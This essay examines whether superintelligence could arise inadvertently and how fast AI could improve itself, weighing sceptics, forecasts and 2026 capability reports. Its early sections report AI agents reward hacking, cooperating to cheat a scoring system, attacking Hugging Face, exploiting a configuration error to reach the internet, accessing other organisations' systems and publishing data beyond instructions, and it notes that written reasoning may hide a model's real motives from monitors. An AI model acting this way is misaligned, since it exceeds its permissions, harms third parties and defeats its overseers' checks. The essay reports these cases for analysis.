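The conditions for creating superintelligence inadvertently are starting to appear. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* carries a notice that OpenAI has placed its GPT-6.2 Astra in the "High" tier for AI self-improvement. But a sudden jump in capability doesn't necessarily lead to faster progress afterward. A reader commenting on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* pointed out that Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, returned to the trend from before Mythos. This is weak evidence because Opus 4.7 was a smaller model, but it counts against the idea that Mythos had already set off runaway progress.

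### Goals nobody chose

The chess engine from the first section, which learns to crash its program whenever it is losing, is an example of what OpenAI calls reward hacking, which means getting high rewards "without actually achieving the intended outcome". In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. Large numbers of the agents worked together to cheat the scoring system. The episode included a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI company that had nothing to do with the test, and nobody at OpenAI had asked for the cheating or the attack.

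Breunig (2026), in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, objects to accounts that treat the agents as having acted independently of their training. AI companies had spent years training them to be persistent, write notes and divide up work with other agents, because customers want those qualities. Earlier OpenAI models usually stopped when they met a barrier, while a newer one often kept trying. On this view, the attack was unexpected, but it came from behaviors that people had deliberately trained.

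Breunig is right about the parts, but the outcome could still be inadvertent, because OpenAI chose to make the agents persistent without choosing what they would persist in doing. The incident is less evidence for the stronger claim that a model has lasting goals of its own, since cheating on one test could be a habit that appears only in tests. Developers have no dependable way to check. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI hoped to "understand what the model's actual goals are" partly by monitoring its written reasoning, but other research, including some from Anthropic, has found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motivations. Whether unchosen goals would be dangerous in a superintelligence is a separate question.

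### Access nobody meant to give

There are plenty of real examples here, and some began with an ordinary human mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case, the model was taking a hacking test and had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. Meta disclosed a similar case in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), which Rep. Lieu's office posted.

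In September, a research model at OpenAI played a more active part by exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. OpenAI's monitors detected this, and the company stopped the run. It then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October according to EconoTimes. In a statement quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company admits that when it argued that the training was safe, it had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

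Hours before it announced the pause, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) describes a case in which agents found information that was already public and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The harm was slight, but nobody had told the agents to publish anything. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 escapes from testing environments.

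None of these systems was a superintelligence. The incidents are relevant because a badly configured test, or an agent that kept looking for a way round an obstacle, was enough to cause them. A more capable system could find more gaps, though better models can also help engineers find and close them first.

### Does anyone stumble into something this hard?

The obvious objection is that superintelligence would be among the most difficult and expensive things ever made, and people don't make such things by accident. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) argues that "we have no idea how to create such machines" and may be many technical innovations away. He regards the hope that AI will work out the missing steps as a way of avoiding the technical details. He blames the Hugging Face attack on negligence, and compares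 it to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a public motorway.

The expense rules out a student building a superintelligence in a bedroom. It is a weaker obstacle for large companies, which already spend huge sums on general ability and get particular abilities, such as Mythos's security skills, without paying for them separately. The difficulty is a better argument, but its strength depends on what present AI systems lack. Rocket engineers had to understand each part of their rocket, whereas AI developers can train a model to do things that none of them could program. A company could therefore create superintelligence without understanding how, if more computing power and better versions of present methods are enough. If superintelligence needs an idea that nobody has had, as Newport believes, a training run is very unlikely to produce it by luck.

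Harm caused by negligence is also inadvertent, as when a careless driver crashes. Newport's diagnosis still matters because it implies that companies could prevent such incidents by taking more care, without giving up AI research.

### The reply that companies are trying

Many people who worry about superintelligence would answer that the objection is out of date, because companies now pursue superintelligence openly. MIRI describes the leading companies' stated aim as AI that can do anything a human can do, and Newport himself complains about their "obsession with superintelligence". In their view, the unintended part would be when the machine arrives, what goals it has, or whether anyone can control it.

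This reply answers the Moon-landing comparison. A crew can set out for the Moon on purpose and still miss its landing site, and high costs don't prevent bad goals or a misconfigured network. Superintelligence could also arrive earlier than planned if a company aimed for roughly human ability and overshot. OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but they have not said where the first limit should be.

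However, this reply replaces the most dramatic scenario, in which a superintelligence appears when nobody was trying to make one, with a large, visible project that staff, investors and governments have many chances to stop. How much those chances help depends on whether people notice trouble in time. OpenAI caught its research model in September, while the training run was still going. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after its first search of about 141,000 test records had missed it.

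Trying to create superintelligence also doesn't show that anyone will succeed. Alchemists openly tried to make gold for centuries and never did, although one of them, Hennig Brand, discovered phosphorus in the attempt.

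## Could machines far surpass human intelligence?

People who doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence may think that no machine could ever far surpass human intelligence, or only that the methods AI companies use today won't produce such a machine. The best-known sceptics mostly defend the second claim, although people often quote them as if they had made the first. A method can fail even when the goal is possible. Alchemists failed to make gold because no chemical process can turn one element into another, but in 1980 physicists in Berkeley used a particle accelerator to turn a minute quantity of bismuth into gold.

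The argument that superintelligence is possible has three premises:

1. The brain is a physical system, and it produces intelligence.
2. Nothing we know of makes the human level a ceiling.
3. Machines have advantages over brains in speed, copying and memory.

If all three are true, machines far more intelligent than humans are very probably possible. The argument includes no date or method for building one.

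### The brain as a working example

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defends the first premise. Every organ in the body, including the brain, appears to be a system of parts that obey physical laws. If engineers simulated the brain's parts closely enough, the simulation would behave roughly as a person does, making it a human-level AI. He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster.

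The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher J. R. Lucas object by citing Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They argue that human mathematicians can see that these statements are true, so their minds can't be following such rules. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had already answered this argument in 1950. He accepted that every particular machine has limits but pointed out that nobody had proved that people are free of them. Chalmers adds that Penrose thinks the brain works by unusual quantum processes, which engineers might be able to use too.

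Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so John Searle's objection that a simulated brain might have no mind doesn't affect this argument. The remaining objection is that something nonphysical might steer the brain in ways no machine could copy. Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence for this stronger claim.

The evolutionary argument is weaker. Evolution may have needed enormous luck to produce intelligent life, and however rare such life is, we were bound to find ourselves on a planet where it had appeared. Our existence therefore proves that matter can produce intelligence, but it is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce.

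### Is there a ceiling, or even a scale?

Evolution shaped the human brain under limits that have little to do with thinking, such as having to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal. The best brain under those limits is unlikely to also be the best possible mind. Chalmers finds it implausible that humans are at a peak from which there is no easy way up. Chess programs kept improving after they reached the level of the world champion.

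He also distinguishes methods of creating human-level intelligence that people can extend to create greater intelligence from methods they can't. People usually create human-level intelligence by having babies, but he points out that getting better at reproduction doesn't make the babies more intelligent. A perfect simulation of an average brain would also be only as intelligent as an average person. But if a learning program, such as today's AI systems, reached human level, its makers could improve the learning method or train it for longer.

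Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, which different minds have in different proportions, so there is no human "level" of intelligence and "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. François Chollet, who designed a well-known set of reasoning puzzles for AI, argued in the same year that all intelligence is specialised for particular kinds of problem. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem.

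There is now some evidence that AI models are good at different things than people are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, used questions that most people can answer but that some AI models get wrong. It reports that people did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions and best on visual ones, while the models did the opposite. Across 19 kinds of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects in pictures.

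However, superintelligence doesn't require a single scale. Bostrom's definition requires much better performance than humans in virtually all domains, and a machine could meet it one domain at a time. Nobody would need to combine its abilities in mathematics, engineering, persuasion and planning into one score. Chalmers also restates his argument without the word "intelligence", using particular abilities such as programming. He admits that it is then an open question which other abilities would improve along with programming, though he thinks science is a likelier candidate than happiness. The theorem covers "every possible problem", but most of those are patternless and nobody will ever need to solve them. It also applies to humans, and it doesn't prevent them from being far more capable than chimpanzees at tasks such as building aeroplanes.

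The objection does hold against less careful claims. In a piece published by the think tank IEET, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers gave a talk on this argument without defining its central terms. Chalmers's written paper does define superintelligence, as AI at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. But nobody knows how to measure the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a human, so the definition is not very exact. Claims about machines "a thousand times smarter" than people have the same problem.

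### Speed, copies and memory

In a 1951 talk, Turing predicted that once machines could think, it would not take them long to "outstrip our feeble powers". He said they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Bostrom writes in his book that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs about two billion cycles in the same time.

These figures overstate the machine's advantage, because a single processor cycle accomplishes very little and the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons all work at once. Speed also doesn't make up for a lack of ability. A dog that thought a thousand times faster still wouldn't learn algebra, and Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as intelligence. But a good scientist who thought a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in about nine hours.

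Companies already benefit from being able to copy AI systems. In September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. No university could train 10,000 identical specialists and put them all on one problem. But copies share blind spots, and even models from different companies do to some extent. In one group of four very similar spatial questions, Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of 18 models failed the same one. The models got that question wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but made only 11 errors on the other three combined. Ten thousand copies are therefore less useful than ten thousand independent experts, who would make different mistakes.

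Computers' advantage in memory is partly theoretical so far. A computer can store a whole library word for word, but current models are poor at learning lasting lessons from experience. This is why the test from Hendrycks and colleagues, described in the first section, gives such weight to forming new memories.

### Does understanding need a body?

Some critics think a machine can't really understand the world unless it has lived in it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found the company AMI Labs, gives this a numerical form in an interview that IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises. A typical large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, trains on some 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments. At three bytes each, that is somewhat under 100 terabytes, and it is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old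 has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

A small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from training on the whole internet's text. LeCun concludes that nobody will ever reach human-level AI by training only on text.

The arithmetic is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. Most of what a child sees is repetitive (the same kitchen, thousands of times), so a byte of vision is probably much less informative than a byte of text. People who are blind from birth also grow up with normal intelligence without any of those 115 terabytes. Their example shows that the number of bytes can't be what matters, but it doesn't show that text is enough, because they still have touch, hearing and a body to move around in.

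In a 1948 report, Turing listed things a machine without a body might learn, such as chess, code-breaking and mathematics. He thought learning human languages would be the most impressive but feared it depended too much on senses and movement. Language turned out to be what machines without bodies learned best. Chollet argues that people get most of their abilities from the culture around them and would achieve little alone on an island. But machines train on much of what that culture has written down. If they do need eyes, limbs or company, engineers can try to provide them, so the need for these things doesn't make superhuman machines impossible. LeCun's own company is working on systems that learn from the physical world.

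### Problems no intelligence can beat

Some tasks leave no room for improvement. For example, a superintelligence playing noughts and crosses against a careful child would draw. Other tasks leave less room than people might think.

Weather is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's conditions grow quickly. If these errors doubled every two days, a superintelligence that measured the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would gain about twenty days of useful forecast, because the errors would need about ten more doublings to reach the same size. Measuring it a million times more accurately would add about forty days. The superintelligence could never predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon three years from now.

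Experiments take time as well. If a drug's side effects appear after five years, somebody has to wait five years to see them. Kevin Kelly uses the mocking term "thinkism" for the belief that thinking alone can solve such problems. Cleverness can sometimes shorten the wait. Working out a protein's shape in the laboratory could take years, and AI systems can now often predict it in minutes, but they learned to do so from decades of laboratory results.

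These limits apply equally to people, so they don't prevent a machine from being far better than people at most things. They matter more for what a superintelligence could do with its ability. The room for improvement over humans is large in mathematics, moderate in medicine and zero in noughts and crosses. Anyone who proposes a scenario in which a machine invents a new weapon overnight has to explain how it could do so without the usual experiments.

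### The case against language models

Nothing so far shows whether companies could build a superintelligence by scaling LLMs, which means making them bigger and training them with more data and computing power. LeCun, Marcus and Newport all say that companies could not. Most AI researchers in a 2025 survey by the AAAI, a professional society, also doubted that scaling present approaches would produce AGI.

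LeCun has said so for years. He told a podcast that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). In an April 2026 lecture, he called the industry's bet on them "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). In July, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he granted that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video from industrial sensors. He made the argument most clearly in Seoul in October, as reported in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that predicting the next word works well in programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, while most of the real world isn't. A teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere without a human backup.

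LeCun's alternative to LLMs is a "world model", a system that predicts how its surroundings will change after each possible action and uses the predictions to plan. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build one, so LeCun has a financial interest in persuading investors that LLMs are a dead end, and the companies he criticises have the opposite interest. Chollet also criticises current methods. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing everyone into LLMs, which implies that the field was already making progress towards AGI.

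Newport goes further than LeCun. In September 2026 he wrote that nobody knows whether superintelligent machines are possible, and that scaling LLMs "won't be nearly enough". He also stresses that AI is much more than LLMs, and that the systems behind self-driving cars and Nobel Prize-winning work on proteins have little to do with them. This is true, but if anything it makes superintelligence more likely, since researchers have other methods to try or to combine with LLMs.

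In October, OpenAI released a model's solutions or partial solutions to 372 mathematics problems. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might work only in subjects where a computer can check the answers. A month later, an AI system helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing". But he noted that Alpöge, a mathematician, had guided the model for months, and argued that an AGI wouldn't have needed him.

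### Which predictions the results of 2026 refuted

Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The night before he heard the news, someone at dinner asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the Lean community has verified the proof. He also quotes a post that says forecasters had expected a proof in 2035 as of a week earlier.

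The proof refutes an argument LeCun used to make. In 2023 he argued that an LLM has some chance of going wrong with every word, so a long answer is almost certain to be wrong. If the chance of error is e per word, an answer of n words is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 10,000-word answer would have about one chance in 22,000 of being right. The formula assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way. When Lean rejects a faulty step, the model can try again, so the errors don't accumulate.

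The phrase "stochastic parrot" in Aaronson's deliberately ironic title is a 2021 label for a program that strings words together without understanding them. The model proved the Riemann hypothesis when nobody had written down a proof for it to rearrange, so many people were wrong to infer from the label that such a program could only rearrange what it had read. The result doesn't settle whether the model understands its proof the way Alpöge does.

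In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a third sceptical position. About twenty years ago, he and his colleagues used to say that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Both have now happened, and he scorns people who respond by choosing a new test. Changing a test can be reasonable, as it was when Deep Blue showed that a machine could play championship chess without being generally intelligent. But a sceptic who changes the test every time should say what result would change her mind.

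### What the results leave open

The clearest evidence for the sceptics comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, which has 544 questions in 136 groups of four similar ones. Each group began with a question that at least one of five AI models had got wrong and at least three out of four people had got right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 18 newer models, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. The main score is much stricter, because a model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each. On this measure Astra scored 92.4%, the top five models averaged about 86%, and the weakest scored 18.6%.

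If Astra's mistakes were spread randomly, it would get 16 in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its higher score means its mistakes cluster on a few questions it nearly always gets wrong. Weaker models are more erratic and sometimes fail a question they have just answered correctly.

Individual volunteers correctly answered the first question of each group 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' accuracy on one try. The researchers didn't ask anyone the same question four times, so people might also look unreliable by the stricter standard. The test is therefore better evidence that the models make elementary mistakes than that people are more consistent.

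The visual results support LeCun more directly. About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and longer reasoning did little to fix them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon spent less effort on reasoning, its strict score fell by 42 points in mathematics but only 3 in vision. This may not last, however. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% on the strict visual measure, its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62.4%, and Astra scored 90.2%.

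None of this tests LeCun's claim about models trained only on text, because the leading models now also train on images, practise on problems with checkable answers and use tools such as Lean. He could be right that a pure language model would never reach human level, but that would matter little to companies that have stopped building them. His claims about robots and cars hold up better, because a machine that can prove a theorem about prime numbers may still be unable to clear a table.

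The mathematical results also don't show how much people contribute. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), an otherwise very enthusiastic account of November's discoveries, says that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The results have not yet changed much outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expects mathematicians who understood the ideas would find some.

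Marcus's question about checkable answers is the most important one still open, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is far more worried than Marcus, sees it in similar terms. He wrote in the post that Mowshowitz quotes that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. Marcus left the question open in October because OpenAI had published too little for anyone to tell how far its results would carry over to other subjects. Software often comes with tests, and a hacker knows at once whether she has got in. It is much harder to check whether a treaty will hold or a research question is worth ten years of work. If machines far surpassed people only where answers are easy to check, they would fall short of Bostrom's "virtually all domains", but they could still do much of what engineers,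 programmers and hackers do now.

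## Could AI improve itself quickly?

A machine that surpassed people at engineering and programming might also surpass them at building AI. The British statistician I. J. Good, who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War, discussed this possibility in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

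AI researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, which means that AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. It becomes an intelligence explosion only if it speeds up until AI far surpasses people in a short time. Good's conclusion therefore needs three premises:

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses them intellectually.
2. Designing such machines is intellectual work, so the machine would do it better than its makers.
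3. Each new machine improves on the last by enough, and soon enough, for progress to keep speeding up.

The last section dealt with the first premise, and the second is hard to dispute. Good gave no argument for the third in his famous paragraph and only wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow. But better designers don't always make faster progress, because the remaining problems may be harder. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls this an open problem about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

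Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records missed predictions, points out that Good also thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument concerns what would happen after such a machine existed. People often quote his remark that it would be the last invention humanity need ever make, but they tend to leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* includes that condition.

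### Thirty-nine months or twenty-six years

Suppose that the first doubling of an AI's capability takes 12 months, and that each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. After ten doublings the AI is 1,024 times as capable, on whatever scale is being used. How long that takes depends on k:

| k | The tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 15 days | about 39 months |
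| 1 | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | just over 5 years | about 26 years |

Two things determine k. A more capable AI does research faster, which shortens the next doubling, but the next doubling may also need more research. If research goes s times as fast after each doubling, and each doubling needs d times as much research as the last, then k = d/s. For example, if research goes twice as fast but the next doubling needs 40% more, k is 1.4/2, or 0.7. If research goes only 10% faster and the next doubling needs 32% more, k is 1.2.

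When k is below 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, 12/(1 − k) months. For k = 0.7, that is 40 months. The AI would complete its first ten doublings in about 39 months and all the rest in the remaining month or so. The twentieth doubling would take about ten hours.

No real system could do this, because training a leading model takes weeks or months and building a chip factory takes years. At some point the AI would have to wait for one of these, and k would rise, but the formula doesn't predict when. If the process stalled after three doublings, the AI would be eight times as capable, which might mean a very good product, but if it stalled after ten, the world would have changed a great deal before the limit mattered.

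It would also be hard to tell early on which path AI was following. The first three doublings take 26 months if k is 0.7, 36 months if it is 1, and 44 months if it is 1.2. Since there is no agreed scale for capability, even a careful observer could easily confuse these paths. And k could change along the way.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that it rests on "undersupported growth assumptions", and that people who expect an explosion have mostly assumed the growth they need. In terms of the example, nobody has shown that k would stay below 1 for long.

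One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers take the easy ones first. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers doubled the capacity of their chips about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but they had to spend vastly more on research to keep it up. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper cites one leading estimate that research productivity fell eighteen-fold over the period. Another *Summary* gives drug and agricultural research as further examples, and stresses that even a small decline becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

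The chip example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity means each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the one before. The human engineers didn't become much faster with each doubling, so their employers hired more of them. If each doubling had made the engineers even 20% faster, k would have been 1.15/1.2, or about 0.96, and progress would have sped up. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but an explosion only requires researchers to improve faster than the problems get harder.

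That is much less certain for AI software. AI companies have increased their staff and their computing power at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much progress came from better ideas and how much from more chips. Chalmers, who defends the argument for an intelligence explosion, argues that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing helped to invent the computer. This is a reason to think that a small increase in intelligence can lead to much greater achievements. However, it is a single comparison at the human level, and a poor guide to what would happen in the tenth round of self-improvement.

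Thorstad's next objection is about bottlenecks. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work that AI can't speed up. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, they get about 1.8 times as much done. Even if it makes coding instantaneous, they get only twice as much done. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, speaking for himself, used this kind of reasoning to assess how much Anthropic's staff gain from AI.

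Adding workers doesn't always help either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times. But Epoch AI adds that this limit may not be permanent. With a good enough simulator, for instance, the engineers could run many tests at once.

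A bottleneck stops an intelligence explosion only if AI can't remove it, and AI has already removed some minor ones. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes teams that used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. The post also predicts that the tasks AI does worst will take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power may matter more too.

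Thorstad also points to physical limits, since chip components can't shrink for ever and computers need electricity. He is certainly right that growth would end somewhere, but an intelligence explosion would only have to last until AI was far more capable than people. The human brain runs on 20 watts, which suggests that physics allows machines much more efficient than today's.

Together, these objections justify doubting Good's "unquestionably", but they give much less reason to rule out a short burst of three or four fast doublings. Such a burst could matter if AI were already close to human ability when the burst began.

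### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a human in its research organisation worked.

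In November, OpenAI published success rates in a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

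These are large gains for seven months, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Researchers may give harder problems to agents as they come to trust them more, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also have learned which jobs agents are good at and kept the rest for themselves, which would exaggerate it.

Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. This pattern fits Thorstad's bottleneck objection. Even an AI that monitors experiments perfectly saves little time if people still have to write most of the difficult code.

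Deciding what to work on may be the scarcest human contribution. OpenAI reported in September that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, and that people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. Even so, when asked a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents.

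None of these figures measures how fast AI itself is improving. OpenAI acknowledges that overall progress probably won't keep pace with them.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR tried to measure directly how much AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, it studied internal test results and staffing data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results: Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it used to. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

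This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the tests, the new pace was 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. It was only 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. At 1.1 times, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI does best.

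Even a well-established doubling of the pace wouldn't show that k is below 1, because the pace would also double, once, if AI made half the work instantaneous and couldn't speed up the other half. METR would have to see whether the pace keeps rising to tell these cases apart. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent the pace from rising over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the report to mean that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

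Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Public tests may not make up for the missing evidence, because the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, according to another METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

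### What forecasters expected

AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP, the panel of experts and superforecasters, answered its fourth wave of questions, which was about AI research. The organisers designed the wave around the idea that AI-driven research could lead to an explosion of capabilities. One question concerned LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

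The experts' forecast was off by almost five years, though the test was very small. A reader commented that it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI had solved. Still, the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other well-known tests.

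The panel also made forecasts about the wider economy, which gave little sign of an imminent explosion. If AI could replace most skilled staff, tiny companies might become very valuable. The median expert gave only a 5% chance that three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. The median expert also expected the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, which is less than one and a half doublings in six years. Chips will get more efficient in that time, but an explosion within a few years would have to come mostly from better software.

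The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, expects something much faster. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

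METR's report was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even their most aggressive model had given that speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then made several new forecasts. Keeping only the runs of their main model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman researcher. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, gave July or September 2027, and extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.

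The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them depend on the same METR estimate or on what Anthropic says about itself. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year. But the model assumes that better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, which is much of what Thorstad disputes.

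They acknowledge some weaknesses. They published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They warn that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and they could not establish why their earlier model had been wrong. The thin public evidence is probably a bigger problem. Their most important source is a report from which Anthropic removed the most informative evidence, so other forecasters can't check whether that evidence leads them to the same date.

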